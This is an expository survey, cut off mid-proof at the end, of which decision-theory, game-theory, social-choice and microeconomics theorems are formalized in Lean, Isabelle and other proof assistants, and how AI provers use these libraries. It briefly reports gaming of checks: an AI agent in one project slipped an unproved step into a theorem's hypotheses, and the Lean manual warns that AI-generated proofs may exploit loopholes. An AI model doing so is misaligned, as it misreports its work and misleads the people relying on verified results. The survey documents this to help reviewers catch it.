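# Decision Theory, Social Choice and Learning Theory in Formal Proof Libraries, and What AI Theorem Provers Still Lack

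## What is a proof library, and how does an AI prover use one?

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. Its users write their definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A proof library is a collection of definitions and theorems that earlier users have written in that language, which new proofs can build on. Lean is the proof assistant that most research mathematicians and AI companies now use. Isabelle is older and has a large library of its own.

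Mathematicians built these libraries mainly for pure mathematics. Decision theory (how an agent should choose under uncertainty), economic theory and learning theory were added later, and only in part. This partial coverage matters more than it used to, because language models now write formal proofs and because research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) uses theorems from these fields. A model can extend such a theorem in Lean only if the theorem's concepts are already defined there or it defines them itself.

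### What the machine checks

*Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) describes a routine in which the user imports definitions and theorems from a library, writes a statement, writes a proof with the help of tactics, and lets Lean check the result. A tactic is a command that carries out a proof step, such as rewriting with an equation or applying a known lemma. Every theorem in Lean is a type, roughly as "integer" is a type in programming, and a proof is an object of that type, so Lean checks proofs by type checking.

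The kernel does that last job. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines it as the minimum machinery that can construct expressions of Lean's logic and check them. Tactics can have bugs and a language model can write anything, but the kernel must accept or reject the resulting proof object, so a user has to trust only this small program. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that can be used to check the kernel's results. It can verify all of Lean's main library and runs 20 to 50% slower than the original.

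A short example shows what the language looks like. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, needed the notion of a probability vector on a finite set S. The definition opens with `class StochasticVec (x : S → ℝ) where`, which reads: "a function x from S to the real numbers is a stochastic vector if the following hold." Two conditions come next:

- `nonneg : ∀ s, 0 ≤ x s`, or "for every s, the value x(s) is at least zero";
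- `rowsum : ∑ s, x s = 1`, or "the values add up to one".

One of Zhang's theorems concerns a matrix P whose rows are stochastic vectors, so that each entry is the chance of moving from one state to another. If every state can reach every other, and the possible return times to a state have no common divisor greater than 1, then `∃! μ : S → ℝ, StochasticVec μ ∧ Stationary μ P`, which means that P leaves exactly one stochastic vector μ unchanged. The proof shows that a high enough power of P pulls all probability vectors closer together, then applies Banach's fixed point theorem, which states that such a map has exactly one fixed point. Zhang did not have to prove Banach's theorem because the library already had it.

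### The main libraries

Lean's library is Mathlib. In August 2026, by Rothgang's count, it held 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of which Lean generates automatically. It had 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept a contribution. Reviewers check every contribution, and they want general definitions that fit together across all of mathematics.

Isabelle has a core library that about 15 people actively maintain. It also has the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), where authors submit developments and referees judge them, as at a scientific journal. In 2025 the AFP held 929 articles by 566 authors, with about 300,000 lemmas, according to slides from EuroProofNet, a European research network on formal proof. The AFP's *About* page says that the maintainers continuously test entries against the current release of Isabelle, which keeps old entries working.

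Three other systems come up occasionally. Rocq, called Coq until recently, is based on a type theory similar to Lean's. Mizar dates from the 1970s and uses set theory and a notation close to ordinary mathematical prose. HOL Light has an unusually small kernel, and Thomas Hales's team used it for much of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing.

### Gaps that compile: sorry and axioms

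Lean can compile a file with a proof missing. The author writes `sorry` where the proof should go, Lean prints a warning, and later theorems can use the unproved one as if it were established. This is a sensible way to plan a long proof, but it can mislead anyone who reads only the final theorem. The editor puts a double check mark next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the mark appears even when something the theorem depends on contains `sorry`.

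The remedy is the command `#print axioms`, which lists everything a theorem assumes without proof, directly or through other theorems. An axiom in Lean is simply a statement that someone has postulated. Three are standard:

- equivalent propositions are equal;
- related elements become equal when one forms a quotient;
- from any nonempty type one can choose an element.

A `sorry` anywhere in the chain appears in the list as a fourth axiom, `sorryAx`. Authors can also add their own axioms, and a single false one can make every statement provable. An example in Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the same manual, postulates a falsehood and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line. Some proofs also use Lean's compiler to speed up a calculation. These proofs list an additional axiom, which shows that they rely on the whole compiler as well as the kernel.

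The manual is stricter about proofs by AI systems. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones, since both may exploit any loophole in the system. It recommends checking such proofs with a tool named comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel, and checks that it proves the statement in that file. The user then has to trust very little besides the statement itself.

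### Fidelity

A formal statement has fidelity if it means the same as the informal theorem, and the kernel cannot check this. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful Lean version assumes that the set is nonempty and concludes that some point x in it satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for all y in it. A second version omits the nonemptiness assumption and is false, since the empty set contains no maximum point. A third swaps the quantifiers, so that for each y there only has to be some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because we can take x = y.

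The false version does limited damage, because no one can prove it. The trivial version is worse because the kernel accepts its proof, and it enters the library under the name of a famous theorem. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found some drift in meaning in 19% of a leading translation system's statements.

Automatic tests catch only part of this. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes checkers that look for counterexamples and for vacuous theorems, whose assumptions nothing can satisfy, but acknowledges that spotting many defects requires understanding the mathematics. In *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), an AI agent formalizes economics papers. One model then translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and a second model compares the result with the original. Garg acknowledges that models used as judges may overlook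 the same errors as the model that wrote the Lean.

In Garg's project, the agent also sometimes assumed a step it should have proved, by adding it to the theorem statement as a hypothesis. `#print axioms` does not reveal this, because a theorem's hypotheses are not axioms. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. To check a theorem that a function is convex, for example, a reader has to look up how the library defines "convex".

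### Coverage levels

"Lean has this theorem" can mean several different things. Five coverage levels keep them apart:

- In a main library: Mathlib, Isabelle's core library or the AFP. Experts have reviewed the entry, and someone keeps it working as the system changes.
- In a maintained separate package, such as CSLib for computer science, the economics libraries, or Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library that follows Mathlib's conventions. Definitions may clash between packages. Rothgang gives that warning about LeanPool, which collects significant Lean projects in one place.
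- In a one-off project: code for a single theorem or paper. The formal proof of Carleson's theorem on Fourier series ran to 35,000–40,000 lines, including many basics that would suit Mathlib, but until someone moves them there a new proof can use them only by depending on the whole project.
- Stated without proof: the definitions and the statement exist, and the proof is `sorry`. The repository Formal Conjectures consists largely of such statements.
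- Not found.

"Not found" means only that a search turned up nothing, so the result may still exist. Mathlib often has a result in a form that a newcomer would not look for. For instance, it has no separate definition of a vector space because it defines only modules, which include vector spaces as a special case. A theorem about probabilities on a finite set may likewise be covered by a far more general theorem about measures. One-off projects are even harder to find, although registries such as Reservoir and Palomar help.

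Every such finding also needs a date, because the libraries change. In 2026, one team of three authors added more than thirty entries to the AFP, including one on Nash equilibria. The meaning of an existing statement can also change when a definition it uses is changed. The maintainers of LeanEval, Lean's public benchmark of hard formalization problems, pin each version of the benchmark to particular library versions. They check that the statements compile on both supported versions of Lean, but not that they mean the same thing in both.

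### What a language model takes from a library

An AI prover is a language model that writes Lean code, runs Lean, reads the errors and tries again. It uses the library in four ways.

An AI prover needs definitions in which to state the goal. Often a human expert has already written the statement. In ProofBench, a benchmark from the company Vals AI that Epoch AI describes, each problem comes with a vetted Lean statement, and the model gets up to 40 turns with Mathlib search and code execution to prove it. When the model has to write the statement as well, the task becomes autoformalization. *AIProver* (2026) instructs its agents to look up the library's own predicate for each property in the text, read its definition, and use it if and only if it matches. An agent that spells the property out instead has written a different statement, even if the two are equivalent. The library's lemmas are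 about the named predicate, so they do not apply to the spelled-out version until someone proves that the two agree.

A typical proof also has dozens of small steps that someone has already proved as lemmas, and the difficulty is finding them. Loogle searches Mathlib by the shape of a statement, Leansearch takes a description in English, and the tactic `exact?` looks for a lemma that finishes the current goal. Models without such tools tend to guess. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) found that references to nonexistent Mathlib results were among the most common errors on *FATE*, a benchmark in advanced algebra. The agents in *AIProver* can search Mathlib's source text directly, which should make most of these errors avoidable.

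Tactics also rely on the library. For example, `simp` simplifies a goal using rules that library authors have marked for it. It handles more routine steps in a well-developed area than in a new one, which has few such rules.

Finally, developers train provers on Lean code, including existing proofs. They also use Lean's acceptance or rejection of a proof as a training signal. When a field has few formal proofs, the training data contains few examples of how to express its ideas formally.

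### Missing lemmas and missing definitions

Gaps in a library are of two kinds, with quite different consequences. If a lemma is missing, the prover can prove it. This sometimes takes a surprising amount of effort. Zhang wrote about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project, for one formula for a conditional expectation that a human reader would accept at a glance. But the kernel checks the new lemma like any other, so the gap doesn't introduce a new source of error.

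Garg lists four ways to handle a missing result: wait for another library to supply it, assume it, prove it, or find a proof that does without it. Only assuming the result leaves something unproved. The project assumed standard results on computational complexity for two papers and proved facts about Gaussian variables for others. In one case, the agent worked around a missing fact about linear programs. Zhang also chose a different route, because the usual convergence proofs use differential equations and Mathlib has little on them.

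If a definition is missing, the prover has to invent it, and the kernel will accept almost any grammatical definition. In FATE's hardest set, 38% of the problems needed concepts that Mathlib lacked, an average of 2.4 per problem. Jiang and colleagues wrote those definitions and left only the lemmas to the models. The problems in Lean's LeanEval need at most about a page of new set-up.

One of them also asks for definitions. The "Jacobian challenge" on the leaderboard at Lean's site leaves blank the definition of the Jacobian, a geometric object associated with each algebraic curve. It then requires proofs that the object has the right dimension and that suitable maps out of the curve factor through it in exactly one way. Any other object would fail these tests. Requiring such proofs is a good way to check a definition when a theorem characterizes the concept. Corrigibility, the property of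 an AI system that it lets its operators correct it or shut it down, has no agreed theorem of that sort, so a prover could define it badly and still prove everything it set out to prove.

### Preference and probability

Nearly every theorem of decision theory uses a preference relation, which specifies, for any two options in a set, whether one is at least as good as the other. For example, a person might rank tea above coffee and coffee above water. Theorists usually require the relation to be complete (any two options are comparable) and transitive (if tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee as water, then tea is at least as good as water).

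A lottery assigns probabilities to finitely many outcomes, for example a half chance of £100 and a half chance of nothing. In Lean, a lottery is Zhang's stochastic vector. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery p is the weighted average Σ p(x)u(x). If u is the square root of the amount in pounds, the example lottery has expected utility ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, while £36 for certain has utility 6. Someone who maximizes expected utility takes the £36, although the lottery pays £50 on average.

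When outcomes form a continuum, finite sums are not enough, and probability is defined using measure theory. A sigma-algebra is the collection of sets that count as events. It contains the whole space and is closed under complements and countable unions. If someone rolls a die and reveals only whether the result is odd or even, the sigma-algebra has four events: odd, even, "anything" and "nothing". It does not include "the roll was a six". A probability measure assigns each event a number from 0 to 1 and assigns the whole space 1. The probability of a union of countably many non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities. For a random point between 0 and 1, the probability of an interval can be its length. Each point then has probability zero, so a table of the probabilities of individual outcomes could not describe this measure.

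Expected utility now becomes an integral, and in Mathlib, as Rothgang mentions, the integral of a function that is not integrable is 0. This convention can mislead a careless formalizer. For example, the St Petersburg gamble pays £2 with probability ½, £4 with probability ¼, £8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each term adds £1 to the average, so the average is infinite, but Mathlib's integral returns 0. If a formalizer defines an agent only as maximizing the integral of its utility, and utility equals money, that agent prefers a certain penny to this gamble. The usual fix is to assume that the integrals exist, and a reader who checks fidelity should look for that assumption.

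A Markov kernel, which is unrelated to Lean's kernel, assigns a probability measure to each input in a measurable way. In a medical test, for example, a sick patient might test positive with probability 0.9 and a healthy one with probability 0.05. Statisticians use Markov kernels to describe experiments like this, and also randomized decision rules, which take what the agent observes and return a distribution over actions. Zhang points out that, despite its name, Mathlib's predicate `IsMarkovKernel` means only that each input receives a probability measure. It does not imply the Markov property, by which the next state depends on the present state and not on earlier ones. To get a Markov chain, Zhang combines a kernel from the state space to itself with a starting distribution. Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem then gives a probability measure on infinite sequences of states.

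## Which results in decision theory, games and social choice are already formalized?

Most of the famous theorems about voting, games and expected utility have formal proofs, but hardly any are in Mathlib. The older proofs are mostly in Isabelle's AFP, and the newer ones are in separate Lean packages from 2025 and 2026. Some of these packages are nearly finished, and others are little more than lists of theorem statements.

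### Mathlib

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has one if the players may randomize. Morrison's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem* set this result as a LeanEval problem in 2026 and reported that Mathlib had "no game theory at all". Searches for terms such as "Nash" and "best response" returned nothing relevant. Mathlib did have the set of probability vectors on a finite set, which can represent a player's randomized strategies, but the problem file had to define games and equilibria. AI provers solved the problem four times between May 25 and June 2, 2026.

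Morrison also found no proof of Nash's theorem in any other major proof assistant. That is no longer true, because the AFP published one that same May.

Combinatorial game theory, the study of games like Nim in which players take turns and no information is hidden, is a different subject with a similar name. The Lean community's *Lean projects* page lists a separate library for it.

Morrison's search terms did not cover preferences or social choice. The Lean projects described below define their own preference relations, which suggests that Mathlib has little on either topic. Mathlib does define general transitive and total relations, and it has a few modules on statistical decisions, which deal with risk and estimation.

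### The Archive of Formal Proofs

Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Arrow's theorem, its best-known result, states that if a rule for collectively ranking three or more options respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two, it always copies the same person's ranking. Freek Wiedijk proved this in Mizar in 2007. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, gave two proofs in Isabelle and derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a corollary. That theorem states that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates, and no voter can gain by misreporting preferences, one voter dictates the result. Nipkow also discusses gaps the work revealed in the published literature.

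Peter Gammie's 2008 AFP entry covers classical results from Amartya Sen's work. These include the liberal paradox, the result that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let each of two people decide one private matter.

Manuel Eberl's 2016 entry covers social decision schemes, which take everyone's preferences and return a lottery over the options. According to Paulson's announcement, the entry proves the main properties of two such schemes. In random dictatorship, a randomly drawn person chooses. In random serial dictatorship, people take turns in random order, and each narrows the remaining options to their favorites.

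Eberl compares lotteries by stochastic dominance. Lottery p dominates lottery q if, for every option x, p gives at least as high a chance as q of an outcome at least as good as x. The entry proves that two standard definitions of this agree. It also adds commands to Isabelle that take specific preference profiles and automatically derive what a well-behaved scheme must do on them. These commands help with impossibility proofs, which often work by finding a few profiles whose requirements contradict each other. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *games and economics* page lists two impossibility theorems co-authored by Eberl, one on strategy-proofness and efficiency and one on multi-winner elections. It also lists a formalization of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auctions, in which winners pay for the loss their presence causes the other bidders, so that honest bidding is optimal.

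For individual choice, the central entry is by Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. The theorem concerns an agent who ranks lotteries. It shows that the agent ranks them by expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies two further axioms:

- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
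- Independence: if p is better than q, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the order.

Parsert and Kaliszyk also contributed an entry on the First Welfare Theorem of economics.

The Nash entry is by Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), who used AI assistance for the proof engineering. Besides Nash's theorem, it contains reusable definitions of best responses and dominant strategies, and a proof that every finite ordinal potential game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. In such a game, a single function on strategy profiles rises whenever a player makes a profitable change, so profitable changes eventually run out.

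In earlier Rocq work, *A Library for Algorithmic Game Theory in Ssreflect/Coq* (Bagnall, Merten and Stewart, 2017) formalized several equilibrium concepts and used them to bound the efficiency lost to selfish routing in a computer network.

### Two libraries called EconCSLib

In 2026, two groups independently started Lean libraries for computational economics, both named *EconCSLib*. The one by Bei, Ma, Jing and colleagues (2026) is meant to do for the field what Mathlib does for pure mathematics. It has over 40,000 lines of Lean and over 1,300 theorems and lemmas, and adds no axioms. A Lean expert writes the main definitions, and language models help with the proofs.

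The library starts from small definitions and adds assumptions only in the theorems that need them. For example, a strategic game consists of a set of strategies for each player and a payoff function. The definition does not require the sets to be finite, so a theorem about finite games needs finiteness as a hypothesis. Voting, matching and mechanism design all use the same definition of preference, a reflexive, transitive and total relation.

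In social choice, Bei and colleagues have complete proofs of Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In mechanism design, they have formalized VCG mechanisms and Myerson's optimal auction, which maximizes a seller's expected revenue. They have also proved that the Gale–Shapley algorithm finds a stable matching, one in which no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The mathematical part of the library contains several fixed-point theorems, strong duality for linear programs, and a minimax theorem for zero-sum games. Coverage elsewhere is uneven. Kuhn's theorem, which relates two ways of randomizing in a sequential game, is planned but not yet proved.

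The library also has formal statements of open problems, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. One asks whether indivisible goods can always be divided so that nobody would envy another person's share after any single item was removed from it. Bei and colleagues say the answer is yes for up to three people and unknown for four or more. A prover can work on the question using the library's definitions of an allocation and envy.

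Garg's library is organized by research paper. By July 2026 it had 986,391 lines of Lean, covering 20 complete papers and parts of four more. Garg wrote 14 of the 20, and the others include Gale and Shapley's original paper on stable matching. Each paper's folder has a short file of definitions and theorem statements for people to check against the original. The agent moves results it judges useful for other papers into a shared library. The shared code on probability has 76,470 lines and includes Markov decision processes, which are models of a decision-maker acting over time, where each action affects which state comes next. The code on voting, rankings and fair division has 23,773 lines.

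Garg's library is about 25 times as long as Bei and colleagues' library, but length is a poor measure of how much a new proof can safely reuse. Garg says that people check the statements taken from papers but not the shared concepts, and that the project favors speed while Bei and colleagues' favors human curation. Bei and colleagues' library is the better starting point for a definition that other work will depend on. Garg's project has since been renamed *AppliedModelingLib*.

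### GameTheory

The broadest Lean collection on games is the GameTheory package, published by the developer elazarg. Its June 2026 documentation, *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, lists Nash's theorem, von Neumann's minimax theorem, and Kuhn's theorem for four representations of sequential games. It also lists a folk theorem, which describes the payoffs that patient players can sustain in a repeated game. In cooperative game theory, the package includes the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a group's earnings among its members, with a proof that it is the only formula satisfying certain axioms.

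The list also includes Arrow's theorem, but only in "one direction", the nearly obvious fact that a dictatorship respects unanimous preferences and compares options pair by pair. Arrow proved the converse, that with three or more options only a dictatorship does both. A careless reader or an AI agent searching for "Arrow" could easily mistake this entry for his theorem.

The developer has since rewritten the package. Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, dates the final release of the old version to August 13, 2026 and a release of the new one to September 7. The current documentation, *Game Theory in Lean4*, covers more topics, including stochastic games, learning and auctions. A separate part classifies the difficulty of computing equilibria. It includes a proof that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PPAD,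 a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. This part is not yet in the stable release because a package it depends on needs Mathlib features missing from the version GameTheory uses.

The rewritten package also avoids the problem that Mathlib's integral has with the St Petersburg gamble. It allows expected utility to be infinite, so a gamble with infinite expected gains is worth +∞ rather than 0. If the expected gains and losses are both infinite, no expectation exists, and the comparison fails explicitly. The core covers only discrete probability distributions, so it excludes games where a player draws a strategy from a continuum.

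The developer compares GameTheory with another library, MathEconLib. Web searches in December 2026 found no page for it.

### Utility theory in Lean

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. It bundles the preference relation with its axioms and reports proofs that a utility function exists and is essentially unique.

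The continuity axiom printed in the paper is too strong. The usual axiom applies when p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r. Li's version applies whenever p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r, but it still requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than q.

Suppose that p is strictly better than r, and let q = p. The axiom then gives a weight α strictly between 0 and 1 for which αp + (1 − α)r is strictly better than p. For example, someone who prefers £100 to nothing would have to prefer some gamble between the two to a certain £100. But independence implies that p is strictly better than αp + (1 − α)r, because p is strictly better than r and mixing each of them with p preserves that order. This is a contradiction, so no lottery can be strictly better than any other.

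The printed axioms therefore describe only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries, and a constant utility function represents that agent. Lean's kernel would not flag this, and neither would `#print axioms`, because Li's conditions are hypotheses rather than declared axioms. The repair is to make both comparisons strict, but someone would have to rerun the proof to find out whether it still works. The AFP entry is the safer reference for now.

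Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, give a Lean version of a well-known theorem of Wakker's on when an additive representation exists for options with several attributes, such as a job's salary and its free time. An additive representation gives each attribute its own value function and ranks options by the sum. The Lean version contains no `sorry` and uses only Lean's standard axioms, but it takes the hardest part of the construction as a hypothesis. They say so openly and name every such hypothesis, which is good practice. Still, "kernel-clean" in the title does not mean that they prove Wakker's theorem from its usual assumptions.

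They do prove, without such a gap, that certain ordered sets have a continuous utility function. Their main claim is that the missing hypothesis, which they identify with the "hexagon condition" of measurement theory, does not follow from the other axioms. As evidence, they give a model that satisfies those axioms and, according to the abstract, violates the condition.

This can't be right for the textbook version of the condition. Write (x, a) for an option with salary x and free time a. The condition states that if (x, c) is as good as (z, b), and (z, a) is as good as (y, c), then (x, a) is as good as (y, b). Suppose that a preference has an additive representation with value functions V and W. The first two comparisons become

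V(x) + W(c) = V(z) + W(b) and V(z) + W(a) = V(y) + W(c).

Adding the equations and cancelling V(z) and W(c) gives V(x) + W(a) = V(y) + W(b), which is the third comparison. So every additive preference satisfies the condition, and Li and colleagues say their model is additive. The Lean theorem they cite is named more narrowly, for the lack of a "dense refined grid", a set of measuring points used in one method of building the value functions. Either their formal condition differs from the textbook one, or they claim more in the abstract than the theorem proves.

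A related project, *Geometric Formalization of First-Order Stochastic Dominance in N Dimensions* (2025), extends stochastic dominance to outcomes with several dimensions. It uses a geometric approach to rely as little as possible on advanced integration theory.

### EconLib4 and EconLib

*EconLib4* has 12,500 lines of Lean on subjects from voting and auctions to cryptography and prospect theory. Its website lists 253 theorems and about 210 open proofs, each marked with `sorry`. Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Myerson's auction have the status "stated". The finished results include put-call parity, an elementary relation between option prices, and a bound on regret in online learning.

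Some of the statements also need work. The site's sample code defines a VCG mechanism as an allocation rule, a payment rule and a proof that honest bidding is optimal. The theorem that VCG mechanisms make honest bidding optimal would then be true by definition, and anyone who wanted to show that a particular auction is a VCG mechanism would have to prove that honest bidding is optimal in it.

EconLib, without the 4, is a project of the company Axiom Math. According to ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on AI, EconLib, and the Future of Economic Theory*, it aims to use AI and formal verification to make foundational economic theory more precise. Fortune reported in June 2026 that its first public result concerned Aumann's agreement theorem. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then receive different information. The theorem says that if their updated probabilities for an event are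 common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

Aumann's agreement theorem now has a complete formal proof. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* repository contains the AI prover's raw output and a version cleaned up by people. The company's system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated without proof. Fortune's description of this as a gap underlying much of information economics and even merger policy seems overblown, since the economists Scott Kominers consulted found the assumption unsurprising and the formal proof is complete.

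### Keeping the proofs alive

Axiom Math guarantees this code only for Lean 4.28.0. Such a limit is normal for a one-off project, but it matters because Lean changes so quickly that an unmaintained proof can become unusable within months. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive where AI agents adapt finished projects to each new version. When the archive moved from a pre-release of Lean 4.34 to the final release, 97 of its 191 projects stopped compiling until agents repaired them.

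The *lean-pool* archive accepts no `sorry` and no extra axioms. In September 2026 it had 211 projects, including Axiom Math's proof of Aumann's theorem, a proof of Nash's theorem, and a library on apportionment, the division of seats in proportion to votes or population. By late November it listed 406 projects.

Its checks on meaning are weaker than the AFP's refereeing. A language model reviewed whether statements matched the results they were meant to express, but its verdicts were not very stable. Ilin compared 69 pairs of reviews, each pair covering the same contribution, and found the same verdict in 37, though the code or the reviewing model had sometimes changed between the two reviews.

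### Inventory

The table gives the date of the entry, or of the document that describes it. "Separate package" means a maintained separate package. One of the three rows for Nash's theorem covers *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, which derives the result from a combinatorial theorem by Scarf.

| Result | Proof assistant | Project | Date | Coverage level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's theorem | Mizar | Wiedijk | 2007 | Main library (Mizar's) |
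| Arrow's and Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems | Isabelle | Nipkow, AFP | 2009 | Main library |
| Arrow's and Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems | Lean | Bei and colleagues | 2026 | Separate package |
| Arrow's theorem, easy direction only | Lean | *GameTheory (Lean 4)* | June 2026 | Separate package |
| Arrow's, Gibbard–Satterthwaite and utility theorems | Lean | *EconLib4* | Undated | Stated without proof |
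| Sen's liberal paradox | Isabelle | Gammie, AFP | 2008 | Main library |
| Random serial dictatorship | Isabelle | Eberl, AFP | 2016 | Main library |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Isabelle | Parsert and Kaliszyk, AFP | July 2018 | Main library |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, with an overly strong axiom | Lean | Li | May 2025 | One-off project |
| Additive utility, with the main construction assumed | Lean | Li and colleagues | June 2026 | One-off project |
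| Stochastic dominance in several dimensions | Lean | *Geometric Formalization of First-Order Stochastic Dominance in N Dimensions* | May 2025 | One-off project |
| Nash's theorem | Isabelle | Ramos and colleagues, AFP | May 2026 | Main library |
| Nash's theorem | Lean | *Game Theory in Lean4*; Ilin's archive | 2026 | Separate packages |
| Nash's theorem | Lean | *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* | Undated | One-off project |
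| Minimax theorem for finite zero-sum games | Lean | *GameTheory (Lean 4)* | June 2026 | Separate package |
| Kuhn's theorem, folk theorem, Shapley value | Lean | *GameTheory (Lean 4)* | June 2026 | Separate package |
| Efficiency bounds for selfish routing | Rocq | Bagnall and colleagues | 2017 | One-off project |
| VCG auctions | Isabelle | Caminati and colleagues, AFP | 2015 | Main library |
| VCG mechanisms, Myerson's auction | Lean | Bei and colleagues | 2026 | Separate package |
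| Stable matching | Lean | Bei and colleagues; Garg | 2026 | Separate packages |
| Aumann's agreement theorem | Lean | Axiom Math, kept up to date in Ilin's archive | 2026 | Separate package |
| Envy-free division up to any item, general case | Lean | Bei and colleagues | 2026 | Stated without proof (open problem) |
| Game theory in Mathlib | Lean | Morrison's search | By May 2026 | Not found |

Isabelle and Lean both cover voting and games fairly well. They cover individual choice under uncertainty much less, and Lean still lacks even a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that allows the agent to prefer one option to another. None of these projects lists Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences.

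## How much microeconomics and general equilibrium has been machine-checked?

Proof libraries contain little microeconomics, which studies how individual people and firms choose and trade. They also contain little general equilibrium theory, the branch of microeconomics that looks at the prices of all goods at once, because the demand for one good depends on the prices of the others. Since 2017, the AFP has had a proof of the First Welfare Theorem, which states that competitive markets lead to efficient outcomes. A brief web search in December 2026 found no formal proof of the Second Welfare Theorem, which is a partial converse, or of the theorem that equilibrium prices exist.

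### An economy with two people

In an exchange economy, people trade goods but don't produce them. Each person starts with a bundle of goods, called an endowment. A bundle x lists an amount of each good, and at prices p it costs p·x, the sum of price times amount over all goods. People can afford any bundle that costs no more than their endowment is worth.

An allocation gives each person a bundle of goods. An allocation and a price vector form a competitive equilibrium if everyone has the best bundle they can afford and the bundles add up to no more than the economy contains. An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other feasible allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

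Suppose Ann starts with one unit of wheat and Ben with one unit of wine, so their endowments are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have the utility function xy, where x is the amount of wheat and y the amount of wine. Without trade, each has utility 0. If both goods have price 1, each person has 1 to spend and does best with (½, ½), which gives utility ¼. The two bundles add up to the total endowment, (1, 1), so this is a competitive equilibrium.

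It is also Pareto optimal. Since x + y ≥ 2√(xy), a bundle with utility ¼ contains at least one unit of goods in total, and a bundle with higher utility contains more than one. Making Ann better off without hurting Ben would therefore take more than two units, and only two exist. (Pareto optimality has nothing to do with fairness. Giving everything to Ann is Pareto optimal too.)

The First Welfare Theorem generalizes this. It states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal if everyone's preferences are locally non-satiated, meaning every bundle has a strictly better one arbitrarily close to it.

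To see why the theorem needs this condition, suppose that Ann is indifferent between all bundles. The same prices and allocation still form an equilibrium, because (½, ½) is as good for Ann as any other bundle. But giving Ann's goods to Ben would raise his utility from ¼ to 1 without making Ann worse off, so the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal.

### The Isabelle development

Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Microeconomics and the First Welfare Theorem*, published in the AFP in September 2017, contains a proof of the theorem. The entry has 1,818 lines, with 98 lemmas and theorems, and covers two models. *Formal Microeconomic Foundations and the First Welfare Theorem* (Kaliszyk and Parsert, 2018) describes how the proof works.

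One is the exchange economy, and the other is a private ownership economy, based on the model in which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that equilibria exist. The private ownership economy adds firms, each with a set of possible production plans. A plan lists outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones, so (2, −1, −2, −1) could mean making two units of apple juice from one of apples, two of water and one of sugar. Each firm chooses its most profitable plan at the going prices. People own the firms, so their wealth is the value of their endowment plus their share of the profits.

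Arrow and Debreu's model also has assumptions about the shape of the consumption and production sets, such as convexity. Kaliszyk and Parsert left these out because they found that the First Welfare Theorem doesn't need them. The version of the AFP entry documented in *First Welfare Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2021) has a third model, named after Arrow and Debreu, with its own proof of the theorem.

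Textbooks define the basic concepts in different ways, which makes it hard to tell whether a theorem in one book applies to the definitions in another. Kaliszyk and Parsert formalized several variants and proved how they relate:

- For local non-satiation, one textbook asks for a better bundle at distance at most e, and another for one at distance less than e. These are equivalent because the condition has to hold for every positive e.
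- Preferences are convex if a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of the two. Other authors require instead that the bundles at least as good as any given x form a convex set. The proof that these agree uses completeness, since it has to pick out the worse of two bundles.
- Some authors assume monotone preferences, where a larger bundle is always better. This implies local non-satiation, provided that every bundle larger than a possible one is also possible.

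The converse of the last point is false, as Ann's original preferences show. In Isabelle, x > y for vectors means that x is at least as large in every coordinate and larger in at least one. So (2, 0) > (1, 0), but both bundles give Ann utility 0. Kaliszyk and Parsert describe utility functions of this type as monotone, but under their definition that is true only if every bundle contains some of each good.

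### The proof

Let X be the equilibrium bundles, Y the firms' plans, E the endowments and p the prices. The proof has five steps.

1. If someone strictly prefers a bundle to their own, it costs more than they can afford. Otherwise they would have chosen it.
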